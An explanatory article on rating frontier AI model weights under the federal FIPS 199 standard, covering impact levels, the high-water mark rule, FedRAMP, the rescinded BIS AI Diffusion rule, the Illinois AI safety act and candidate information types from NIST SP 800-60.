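# Rating Frontier AI Model Weights Under FIPS 199

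## What FIPS 199 rates and how the rating leads to security controls

Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199) is the United States federal standard for rating information, and the computer systems that hold it, as low, moderate or high according to the harm a security failure could do. Federal agencies use the ratings to decide how much protection each system needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the standard in February 2004 as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, and lists no later version.

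The worked examples in those six pages include contract files, police investigations and the control system of a power plant. A frontier AI model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, and its weights are the learned numbers that hold its capabilities. The drafters had no reason to consider how an organization should rate such weights, and no federal agency appears to have published an answer. The method is general enough to produce one, but it would be an unofficial interpretation of the standard.

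### What model weights are

The kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents takes in text as a string of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through a long fixed sequence of steps, and produces new text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Engineers design the sequence of steps, called the architecture, but training sets the weights. With random weights, the same architecture would produce gibberish. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

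The finished weights are ordinary digital files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND put the weights of frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. A thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

Someone who copies a model's weights comes close to having the model, because nearly all the expense lies in producing them. RAND cites estimates of thousands of years of processor time to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at a reported cost of $78 million, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the work of collecting training data and researching training methods. The thief still needs the model's architecture and computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).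 The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees need to know, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The dollar figures are old, but they matter less than the large gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy running on someone else's machines and cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

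Model weights are easier to contain than most of what an AI company wants to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how that go into building a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. A company can gather its weights on a few secured servers. That makes them a plausible subject for FIPS 199, which rates a definable class of information on an identifiable system.

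### Why anyone would want an agreed rating

Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but RAND's case for a common vocabulary starts from the fact that others now have something to lose too. Each company forms its own view of who might attack it and keeps that view private, often for good reasons. But if a stolen model could threaten national security, one security team's idiosyncratic judgment affects people who had no say in it. Several developers have also published policies that tie a model's dangers to the safeguards it must have. Outsiders cannot judge those promises without some shared understanding of what a given set of safeguards achieves.

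RAND contributed a scale of five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, graded by the strength of the attacker that a developer's defenses could stop. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on this scale, which may be enough against criminals but not against skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* account.

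Even if everyone accepted the grade, it would not show whether level 3 is good enough for what these companies hold. RAND's scale measures the defense, while FIPS 199 rates the harm that would follow if the defense failed, which gives a reason to demand more protection or accept less. FIPS 199 is also practical for a government because federal agencies already have to rate their unclassified systems this way, and private organizations may adopt the method voluntarily.

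### The three objectives and the three levels

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), passed as one title of the E-Government Act of 2002, required NIST to write a standard for categorizing federal information by risk, guidelines on which kinds of information belong in each category, and minimum security requirements for each category. FIPS 199 is the categorization standard. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin that introduced the standard to agencies, described its underlying idea as the simple and well-established one of working out which systems matter most and protecting them accordingly.

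The law names three security objectives, and an organization rates each one separately.

- **Confidentiality** means keeping information from people who have no authority to see it. Its loss is unauthorized disclosure.
- **Integrity** means guarding information against improper change. Its loss is unauthorized modification or destruction.
- **Availability** means timely and reliable access. Its loss is a disruption of access to the information or the system.

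Theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, even though the developer still has its own copy. An intruder who secretly alters the weights causes a loss of integrity. An outage that stops the developer from running the model is a loss of availability. These categories can overlap. For example, deleting the only copy counts as a loss of integrity under the definition, which includes destruction, but it also cuts off access.

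The organization then picks an impact level for each objective. NIST defines the levels by the effect that the loss "could be expected to have" on the organization's operations, its assets, or individuals, and illustrates each level with four kinds of harm.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Limited | Serious | Severe or catastrophic |
| Mission | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effective | Primary functions continue, significantly less effective | The organization cannot perform one or more primary functions |
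| Assets | Minor damage | Significant damage | Major damage |
| Money | Minor loss | Significant loss | Major loss |
| Individuals | Minor harm | Significant harm, without loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries | Severe or catastrophic harm, involving loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries |

Much of this table depends on adjectives such as "significant" and "major". NIST attaches no dollar amount to them, so two honest raters could place the same financial loss in different columns. The mission row is clearer, because at some point an organization either can or cannot do its job. The line between moderate and high is clearest in the last row, where harm to individuals becomes high once somebody dies or suffers a life-threatening injury. A rater who can reasonably expect a security failure to cause deaths can therefore choose high without having to interpret the adjectives.

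NIST joins the four kinds of harm with "or", so any one of them is enough. A failure that could be expected to kill people rates high even if the organization's finances and daily work are unaffected. Whether "individuals" includes people with no connection to the organization is a separate question, and an important one for model weights. There is no level above high.

NIST requires raters to apply the definitions in the context of both the organization and "the overall national interest", so a company cannot base the rating only on its own losses. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), the NIST guideline better known as SP 800-60, explains that the categories reflect the magnitude of the expected harm and not the probability of a breach. The organization considers threats and vulnerabilities later, when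 it assesses its risk. Two developers would therefore give the same weights the same rating, even if one had much better defenses.

### How the ratings combine

The three impact levels written together form a security category, or SC. Raters assign one first to each information type, which is a defined class of information such as medical, financial or investigative records. NIST's general form is:

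SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement organization holds extremely sensitive investigative information. Disclosure would do grave damage, while tampering or an outage would do less, so the category is {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}.

Only confidentiality can also be rated "not applicable", for information that is already public. NIST's example is the content of a public web server. Weights that a developer has released for anyone to download would presumably get the same rating, since RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model gains nothing when everyone can get it.

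A computer system usually holds several information types. For each objective, the system takes the highest level found among them, a rule that NIST calls the high-water mark. A system cannot be rated "not applicable" on any objective. It rates at least low on all three, because its own internal workings always need some protection.

The power plant shows the rule in operation. A plant distributes electricity to a large military installation, using a type of industrial control system known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The system holds two information types: live readings from sensors, and routine administrative information. Disclosure of the sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could do a great deal. The administrative information matters little in any respect. Management at the plant therefore arrives at:

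SC sensor data = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

SC administrative information = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

Taking the higher value in each position gives the first result for the whole system:

SC SCADA system = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

The managers then raise confidentiality by one step, because they judge that an outsider who learned how the system itself works could do more damage than the two information types suggest. The final category is {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}. The calculated rating is therefore a starting point that people who know the system may raise.

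Stine and colleagues then apply the same rule a second time, across the three objectives, to get a single overall level. For the power plant this is high. The two steps fit in one line:

overall level = the maximum, over the three objectives, of the maximum over all information types on the system

Because the rule takes the maximum, one sensitive item sets the level for the whole system. A server holding a single high-rated set of weights is a high-impact system, even if everything else on it is rated low. NIST also requires system data such as password files, network routing tables and cryptographic key information to be protected in line with the most sensitive user information on the system. For a developer, this would include the keys that decrypt its weights. Running programs get no rating of their own because, to keep the method simple, NIST assumes that the ratings of the information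 types already capture the worst case.

### From the rating to controls

Radack called a FIPS 199 rating the "starting point" for choosing security controls, which are the technical or organizational safeguards an agency uses to protect a system. Agencies use several NIST publications to get from the rating to the controls.

SP 800-60 gives a four-step procedure for reaching the rating. The agency identifies the information types on the system, selects a provisional impact level for each objective (NIST suggests levels for common types), reviews and adjusts those levels for its own circumstances, and assigns the system's security category. FIPS 200 then sets minimum security requirements for federal systems. To meet them, the agency starts with the baseline set of controls that matches the system's overall level (low, moderate or high). When Stine and colleagues wrote in 2008, the baselines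 were part of SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls. NIST has since moved them to a companion volume, SP 800-53B, and keeps updating the catalogue, which NIST (2026) cites as Revision 5.2.0.

The agency then tailors the controls, adding, removing, replacing or specifying them to suit particular threats, costs and local conditions, and records its reasons in a security plan. It puts the controls in place and assesses whether they work as intended. A senior official then reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to authorize the system to operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. A mistake in the original rating affects every later step. Stine and colleagues warn that rating a system too high wastes security resources, while rating it too low leaves important operations and assets exposed.

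## Deciding whether the standard applies and which systems to rate

Whether FIPS 199 is mandatory for a copy of a model's weights depends on who runs the computers that hold that copy, and for whom, not on how dangerous the model is. The standard can therefore be mandatory for one copy but not for an identical one, and it usually does not cover a developer's own copies. The only known official rating of model weights under FIPS 199 came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, as part of an export rule that the department never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

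### What the standard covers

NIST made the standard mandatory for all information within the federal government except classified information, and for all federal information systems except national security systems. A federal information system is one that an executive agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organization operates on the agency's behalf.

Under the statutory definition that Stine and colleagues reproduce, a system can be a national security system only if an agency uses or operates it, or someone else does so on the agency's behalf. A private company's computer does not qualify just because a theft from it would threaten national security. The definition includes systems for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for commanding military forces, and for weapons. It also includes systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or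 intelligence missions, except routine ones such as payroll, and any system that processes classified information.

The standard is voluntary outside the federal government. NIST invites state, local and tribal governments to consider it, along with private organizations that make up the country's critical infrastructure. Whether an AI developer belongs in that group is debatable, but it matters little because NIST offers the companion guideline, SP 800-60, to any nongovernmental organization.

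### Five ways of holding the weights

FIPS 199 does not apply to a developer that trains a model on its own machines for its own commercial purposes. This remains true if a federal agency later becomes a customer, because the agency neither uses nor operates the training cluster. But if an agency hired the developer to train a model for the government, the developer would be running the cluster on the agency's behalf, and the agency would have to ensure that the cluster was rated.

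The answer is less clear when an agency buys access to a model that a company hosts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's process for checking the security of commercial cloud services that agencies use. Its assessors examine everything inside an authorization boundary, which encloses the components that make up the service. FedRAMP defines what it assesses as a specific, packaged cloud product that a customer can use, and bases the assessment on what it calls the Minimum Assessment Scope.

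If the company hosts the model itself, at least one copy of the weights should fall inside that boundary, because the servers need them to answer an agency's questions. The training cluster, old saved copies and research copies can stay outside. A software company that only passes an agency's questions to another firm's model may have no weights inside its boundary. Certification of a product with AI features therefore does not show that anyone has examined the security of the underlying model.

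Even weights inside the boundary may not affect the rating. FedRAMP is mainly concerned with federal customers and their data. Its definition of a "catastrophic adverse effect" includes, at a minimum, a severe degradation of the service for 24 hours or more, or unauthorized access to most of the federal customer data in the service. A thief who only copied the weights would cause neither. An assessor could still count the theft as catastrophic, because the definition isn't limited to those two effects. But a provider that considered only the sensitivity of the agency's documents could rate a system moderate even though it also holds a frontier model.

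FedRAMP is also changing its labels. Services that meet the program's high-impact requirements were commonly called "FedRAMP High". FedRAMP (2026) launched consolidated rules on June 24 that use the term "FedRAMP Certification", and FedRAMP had revised those rules twice by mid-July. Anyone who uses the older label in a contract for model hosting should specify which controls it stands for and whether the weights are inside the boundary.

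FIPS 199 plainly applies if an agency installs the weights on its own servers, because the agency operates the system, even if a private company owns the intellectual property. The agency must do the rating, and because of the high-water mark, the weights could raise the level of an office system that previously held nothing sensitive. Weights that anyone can download also need a rating, because tampering or an outage could still disrupt the agency's work.

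If the same weights run on a classified network, the system falls under separate rules for national security systems instead of FIPS 199. This is true even if the weights themselves are unclassified, because the system processes classified information. An unclassified system can also be a national security system if, for example, a military command uses the model to direct its forces. A system that uses the model to help the same command with payroll would normally remain under FIPS 199.

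A law or contract can also require a rating for a developer's non-federal systems. A contract is the simplest way, because an agency or commercial partner can write the exact security category into it. Lawmakers and regulators have addressed model weights in several other ways, only one of which included an impact level.

### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips and added a control on model weights. According to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the new export classification, 4E091, covered the most advanced closed-weight models and left out models whose weights are freely available.

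The FIPS 199 rating appeared in the security conditions for Validated End Users, data center operators that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* restricted where these operators could store or transfer the controlled weights. They could use facilities in countries on a favored list, or facilities elsewhere that companies from those countries owned or operated. They could not use facilities in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

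The guidelines tied security to FedRAMP High. An operator's data centers had to comply with NIST's control catalogue in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, and with nine additional controls that BIS named. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS also required operators to treat advanced model weights as an information type with the highest possible rating:

SC advanced AI model weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

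The guidelines give no reasons for any of the three levels. They also give the same rating to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", although techniques and weights are different kinds of secret and an outage affects them differently. The rating is a useful precedent because it shows that a federal agency thought FIPS 199 could sensibly describe model weights, but it is little help to a rater who has to justify each level.

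BIS added requirements specific to weights. Operators had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly, operators had to determine the outbound data rate needed for legitimate purposes, cap the flow at that rate and monitor it. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for running the model. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second.

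The rule treated holding a model's weights separately from using the model. The guidelines did not prohibit access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. This was consistent with BIS's long-standing position on software. According to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

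The rule barely took effect in practice. GAO, the congressional watchdog, lists the rule's effective date as January 13, 2025 and its main compliance date as May 15, with some provisions delayed until January 2026. On May 13, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The published regulations still included the rating of model weights in late August 2026.

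BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists classification 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. According to the firm, the surviving parts are an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older control on advanced computing products. Neither requires a developer to rate its weights.

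Export controls can still apply to individual models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on July 1 that Commerce was allowing Anthropic to reactivate Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for their users. Since BIS never enforced the Diffusion rule, those controls must have had some other legal basis. Such controls restrict who may receive or use a model rather than rate the harm that its theft would do.

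### The defense act and the Illinois act

In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, with model weights among the components to protect. Congress did not set a FIPS 199 impact level and left the department to match the requirements to the risk. FIPS 199 would not apply where the department runs a model on a national security system.

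Illinois has gone further in regulating developers directly. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on a common template, after those of California and New York. The act's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

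These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. On a natural reading, that phrase includes the weights behind a public chatbot, since users receive the chatbot's answers but not the weights themselves.

Under the text of the act, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state from January 1, 2027, but their duty to have a framework, which includes the security of weights, begins on January 1, 2028. Annual independent audits also start in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same 2028 date for the framework. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* instead gives January 1, 2027 as the date from which developers must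 adopt safeguards for their weights.

The Illinois act sets thresholds of harm instead of low, moderate and high ratings. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. FIPS 199 has a much lower threshold for its high rating, the expected loss of a single life. A developer could therefore conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk under the act and still have to rate its weights high if it used the federal method.

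A developer must also notify the state within 72 hours if it reasonably believes that unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or copying or alteration of them, has resulted in death or bodily injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not meet this part of the definition. This reporting rule is therefore a poor guide to rating, because a FIPS 199 rater has to estimate harm before it occurs.

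A developer could still make FIPS 199 legally binding on itself in Illinois by adopting it in its framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but the act does not prescribe particular ones. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a large developer committed in its framework to rating its weights under FIPS 199 and applying the matching controls, the state could penalize it for failing to do so.

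### Finding every copy

An organization that uses FIPS 199, whether by choice or because the law requires it, has to decide what counts as the system. NIST defines an information system as "a discrete set of information resources" organized to collect, process, maintain, use, share, disseminate or dispose of information. This definition is broad enough that a developer could treat all its computing resources as one system or divide them into dozens.

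An inventory of the weights is the sensible place to start, because a frontier developer rarely has only one copy.

| Place | Why the weights are there | What may share the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training adjusts them continually in the memory of many chips | Other training runs, scheduling and monitoring software |
| Checkpoint storage | The developer saves copies at intervals in case a run fails | Training data, logs, other teams' files |
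| Inference servers | The model needs them to answer users, often from several data centers | Customer data, billing and traffic management |
| Evaluation and research machines | Staff test, modify and study the model | Experimental code and general research tools |
| Backups | The developer needs a way to recover from loss or damage | Backups of unrelated company systems |
| Partner clouds | Another company hosts or sells access to the model | Other customers, the cloud operator's management systems |

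Some copies are more valuable than others. A checkpoint from the first days of training may be of little use to a thief, while one from the last days may be almost as good as the finished model. Developers also make compressed versions, which store each weight with less precision. These can perform nearly as well as the original, so a smaller file or a different name is not a reason to leave them out.

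A boundary around the inference servers alone would leave out the research machines, where a thief might find the same weights behind weaker defenses. A thief needs only one complete copy, so this gap matters even though the narrower boundary would be simpler and would probably satisfy a customer's auditor. The developer can divide its infrastructure into several systems for convenience, but every place in the inventory should belong to one of them.

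### Why shared infrastructure takes the highest rating

Most of these places depend on shared equipment, such as networks, storage clusters and server farms, which has no information types of its own. Stine and colleagues therefore tell agencies to give it the high-water mark of the systems it supports, based on the information it processes, stores or carries.

Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints and its recruitment records on the same storage cluster, and has rated the two systems as follows:

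SC checkpoint system = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

SC recruitment system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

The cluster takes the higher value in each position:

SC storage cluster = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

The recruitment system keeps its own lower rating, although it benefits from the cluster's stronger controls. The cluster is rated by its most sensitive contents because an intruder who controls the storage may be able to copy the checkpoints without logging in to the checkpoint system, however well that system is protected.

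Stine and colleagues generally leave safeguards such as encryption out of the impact rating. On that approach, a backup service keeps the high rating even if it holds only encrypted weights and the keys are stored elsewhere. A developer might object that such a service cannot disclose anything useful. This is a reasonable point about risk, and the developer takes the encryption into account when choosing and adjusting controls.

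A system that holds only low-impact information may also need a higher rating if it provides a way into a more sensitive one. Stine and colleagues give the example of access control information, which may look unimportant until one considers what else on the network it would give access to. A developer's login service contains no weights, but whoever controls it may be able to impersonate the engineers who can reach them. Software that installs updates on the inference servers may also provide a route to the weights. A search for large files would find neither system, so the inventory has to cover routes to the weights as well as copies of them.

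Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make nearly everything in an AI company high-impact, since most of its computers connect to one another somehow. A company can avoid this by grouping systems of similar sensitivity into security zones, as Stine and colleagues suggest, with stricter access rules in the more critical zones. A developer would move the weights onto fewer machines and cut any connections those machines don't need. Recruitment records could then go on ordinary storage. The dedicated devices that BIS demanded in 2025 would have had a similar effect, by keeping other organizations' data off the equipment that held the weights.

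This is hardest on partner clouds, because the developer does not own the equipment and may not know what else runs on it. When information flows from a high-impact system to another organization's moderate-impact one, Stine and colleagues advise both sides to examine the ratings, the controls and the risk of the connection. They may then agree on additional controls, upgrade the receiving system or find another way to share the information. A developer that rates its weights high would need to settle this with the cloud company before sending a copy, since it may have no practical way to inspect the equipment afterwards.

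## Finding an information type for model weights

Once an organization has found every copy of its weights, it has to decide what kind of information they are. This is step 1 of SP 800-60, in which an agency lists every information type that a system takes in, stores, processes or produces, and records why it chose each one. In step 2, the agency chooses provisional impact levels, using a NIST catalogue of information types with suggested levels.

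The catalogue has no entry for model weights. The nearest entries suggest a low confidentiality impact rating, for reasons that mostly don't apply to a frontier model. A developer would do better to define its own information types, which NIST allows.

### A catalogue of government business

*Appendices to Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems* (Stine, Kissel et al., 2008), the second volume of SP 800-60, consists mostly of the catalogue of information types. The catalogue follows the Business Reference Model, a description of the federal government's work published by the White House Office of Management and Budget in October 2007. The model divides 39 lines of business, such as law enforcement and financial management, into 170 narrower functions. NIST made each function an information type and added seven more types.

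The catalogue's entries describe the work that information supports, such as managing water resources or paying employees. A general-purpose model can support many of these functions at once. Suppose an agency used one model both to answer help desk questions and to predict disasters. The catalogue suggests low impact levels throughout for help desk information, but high integrity and availability levels for disaster prediction. The difference makes sense because a wrong or missing disaster warning can kill people. However, both entries suggest low confidentiality, and neither reflects what a thief could do with the model, which would have the same capabilities whichever job the agency had given it.

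The suggested levels are only a first step, and Stine and colleagues warn auditors not to treat them as a definitive checklist. Many entries also list "special factors", which are circumstances that call for a different level.

NIST has been revising the catalogue since at least January 2024, when it released a working draft, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), for comment. The draft contains no impact levels because NIST left them for a later stage. NIST drew the proposed list of information types only from a 2013 version of the Business Reference Model and the National Archives' registry of sensitive but unclassified government information. The text of the draft does not mention AI and focuses mainly on privacy. The draft would also merge the selection and adjustment of impact levels into one step, so the step numbers may change.

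The revision was still under way more than two years later. *NIST Updates* (Takamura, 2026), an April 15 presentation to federal security and privacy staff, listed the new second volume as an upcoming publication. NIST had meanwhile released the 2008 catalogue as a dataset. No public draft appears to have an entry for AI models, so for now a rater has to use the old entries.

### The nearest entries

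Six entries are plausible candidates. The levels in this table are in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability.

| Entry | Provisional levels | Special factors | Fit with model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Development | Low, moderate, low | Confidentiality is moderate if early disclosure would do serious harm, and high in extreme cases | Closest, especially before release |
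| Scientific and Technological Research and Innovation | Low, moderate, low | Confidentiality is moderate if disclosure affects competition for funding or recognition | Models built purely for research |
| Intellectual Property Protection | Low, low, low | Confidentiality is generally moderate for trade secrets | Poor |
| System Development | Low, moderate, low | Integrity can range from low to high | Partial |
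| Key Asset and Critical Infrastructure Protection | High, high, high | None | Only models built for this work |
| General Information | Low, low, low | None, but the agency must consider its own mission | A placeholder |

Research and Development is the closest information type because it includes the development of new products, and a trained model is a new product. Stine and colleagues also tell raters to consider how far disclosure could help "hostile institutions" harm the interests of the US government. That question suits stolen weights because it concerns what the thief could do with them.

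The suggested confidentiality level is nevertheless low. Stine and colleagues reason that many federal research projects involve public universities and that the researchers intend to publish their findings. A developer that keeps its weights secret does not intend to publish them. The special factors allow a high rating in extreme cases, but the example given is an adversary who learns how to counter a security measure or a law enforcement tool. Raters could extend this reasoning to a model that helps people carry out attacks, but they would have to make that argument themselves.

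A low rating for availability is also doubtful once a model has customers. Stine and colleagues chose that rating because most research can tolerate delay. That is reasonable for a model that only the developer's researchers use, but less so for one that other companies have built into their products.

**Scientific and Technological Research and Innovation** has the same provisional levels but a narrower scope. It covers the pursuit of knowledge "as a goal in itself", with no specific link to another government mission. A model that a government laboratory trained only to study how models learn might fit, but a commercial model would not. None of the special factors raises the confidentiality level of unclassified information to high.

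**Intellectual Property Protection** covers the government's work in enforcing intellectual property rights. It would not include a developer's weights, even though they may well be intellectual property. If an agency investigated the theft of a model, its case files might belong here.

**System Development** covers the in-house design and development of software. Another NIST publication, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gives some support for grouping weights with software. In it, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) observe that AI blurs the traditional boundary between code and data, and recommend that secure code storage include model weights and any other parts of a model whose confidentiality, integrity or availability needs protection.

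They also point out that engineers can track versions of source code with established methods, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to keep a full record of what went into them. The moderate integrity level, which can rise to high, therefore seems a reasonable start for weights. The low confidentiality level does not, because Stine and colleagues justify it by saying that developers usually distribute this information to users, which is true of openly published weights but not of closed ones.

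**Key Asset and Critical Infrastructure Protection** is rated high on all three objectives. It covers finding and fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and Stine and colleagues warn that disclosure could pose a catastrophic threat to human life. A related entry, Catastrophic Defense, has the same ratings and covers developing countermeasures to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism.

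These entries might suit a model that an agency trained specifically to find weaknesses in the power grid or to design such countermeasures. A general-purpose model is not part of either mission, even if a thief could use it to cause the same kind of disaster. A developer that fears its model could help someone build a biological weapon may be tempted to choose one of these entries because the levels look right, but it would then be settling the rating before doing the analysis. A reviewer could fairly reject the written reasons because they would concern government counterterrorism files.

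**General Information** is the catch-all for anything the Business Reference Model leaves out. Weights technically fit, but the low levels suggested for this type were not set with weights or any other specific kind of information in mind. Stine and colleagues say that different kinds of information in this group are likely to need different levels, and that agencies must assess them in the context of their missions. A rater who puts weights here therefore still has to assess them instead of simply adopting the suggested levels.

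### Two minimums for confidentiality

Two rules, one on trade secrets and one on controlled unclassified information, can raise a low confidentiality rating to moderate, whichever entry the rater starts from.

Stine and colleagues state in three entries that trade secrets will "generally" have moderate confidentiality, because laws prohibit their unauthorized disclosure. In the first volume, they require a minimum confidentiality level for any system that holds information subject to the Trade Secrets Act, but they do not specify the level there.

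US law generally treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not have it. The closed weights of a frontier model should normally qualify. Selling access through an interface does not change this, but publishing the weights for anyone to download does.

The Trade Secrets Act restricts federal employees, so this minimum matters most when an agency holds a company's weights. A company that adopts FIPS 199 voluntarily should still apply the minimum to its own copies. Otherwise it could rate its most valuable secret lower than a government customer would.

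Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. NIST quotes CUI program guidance that the confidentiality level of CUI should be no less than moderate. The protection requirements also apply to contractors, universities and others that receive or use CUI under agreements with the executive branch.

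A company's weights do not become CUI merely because they are dangerous. If the company trained the model for its own purposes, with no government information or agreement involved, they would ordinarily fall outside the program. They might fall within it in several situations:

- An agency hires the company to train a model on the government's behalf.
- An agency supplies CUI as training data. Models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so the agency would need to decide whether the weights themselves require the same protection.
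- A company gives its weights to an agency as confidential business information.

In each case the answer would depend on the agreement and on whether the information belongs to a category in the CUI registry.

The two minimums do not add up. Weights that are both a trade secret and CUI still start at moderate, and the rater may go higher. If a developer takes the Research and Development entry and applies the trade secret minimum, it gets:

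SC closed weights = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

This is well below the high rating that BIS gave advanced model weights on all three objectives in 2025. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the catalogue's levels are provisional and the developer still has to adjust them for the harm that disclosing its particular model could do. But a developer that used the catalogue's levels without adjusting them would have a rating that nobody had worked out for AI models.

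### Defining types for weights

An organization can define a new information type if no existing entry fits its information. Stine and colleagues say that an agency may identify types that are missing from the catalogue, and FIPS 199 describes an information type as a category defined by an organization or, in some cases, by a law or regulation. BIS took this approach when it declared advanced AI model weights to be an information type.

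The catalogue has no provisional levels for a type that an organization defines itself, so the rater applies the FIPS 199 definitions directly. Stine and colleagues advise considering every known variant of the information and every use the system makes of it. Compressed and fine-tuned copies can therefore usually share a type with the original model, as long as the rater considers what each copy could do.

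Five information types would cover most of a frontier developer's needs. The impact levels below come from the closest parts of SP 800-60 and are only starting points.

| Type | What it covers | Starting levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Complete models that nobody outside the company uses, including retired ones whose weights are still secret | Moderate, moderate, low |
| Served weights | Complete models that outsiders use through an interface but cannot download | Moderate, moderate, no suitable default for availability |
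| Published weights | The developer's own copies of models that anyone can download | Not applicable, moderate, moderate |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies saved during training that are well short of the finished model | Moderate, moderate, low |
| Encryption keys | Keys that can decrypt any of these weights | The same as the weights they protect |

**Unreleased and served weights** need separate information types mainly because outsiders depend on served weights, so tampering or an outage could do more harm. Theft may be equally harmful for both. Weights move from the unreleased type to the served type when the developer launches the model, and they move back when it retires the model.

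The label "unreleased" could cause confusion in Illinois, whose AI safety act seems to use the word for served weights too. A developer covered by the act could call its first type "undeployed weights" instead.

**Published weights** need no confidentiality protection, but the developer still has to look after its own copies. Stine and colleagues explain that an organization cannot protect the integrity or availability of copies it has distributed to the public, but it can maintain reliable copies on systems it controls. The starting levels in the table come from NIST's example of public information on a web server, which has moderate impact levels for integrity and availability.

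A move into this type is permanent in practice, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A theft does not automatically have the same effect. If the weights have reached only one criminal group, the developer still has a good reason to keep its own copies secret.

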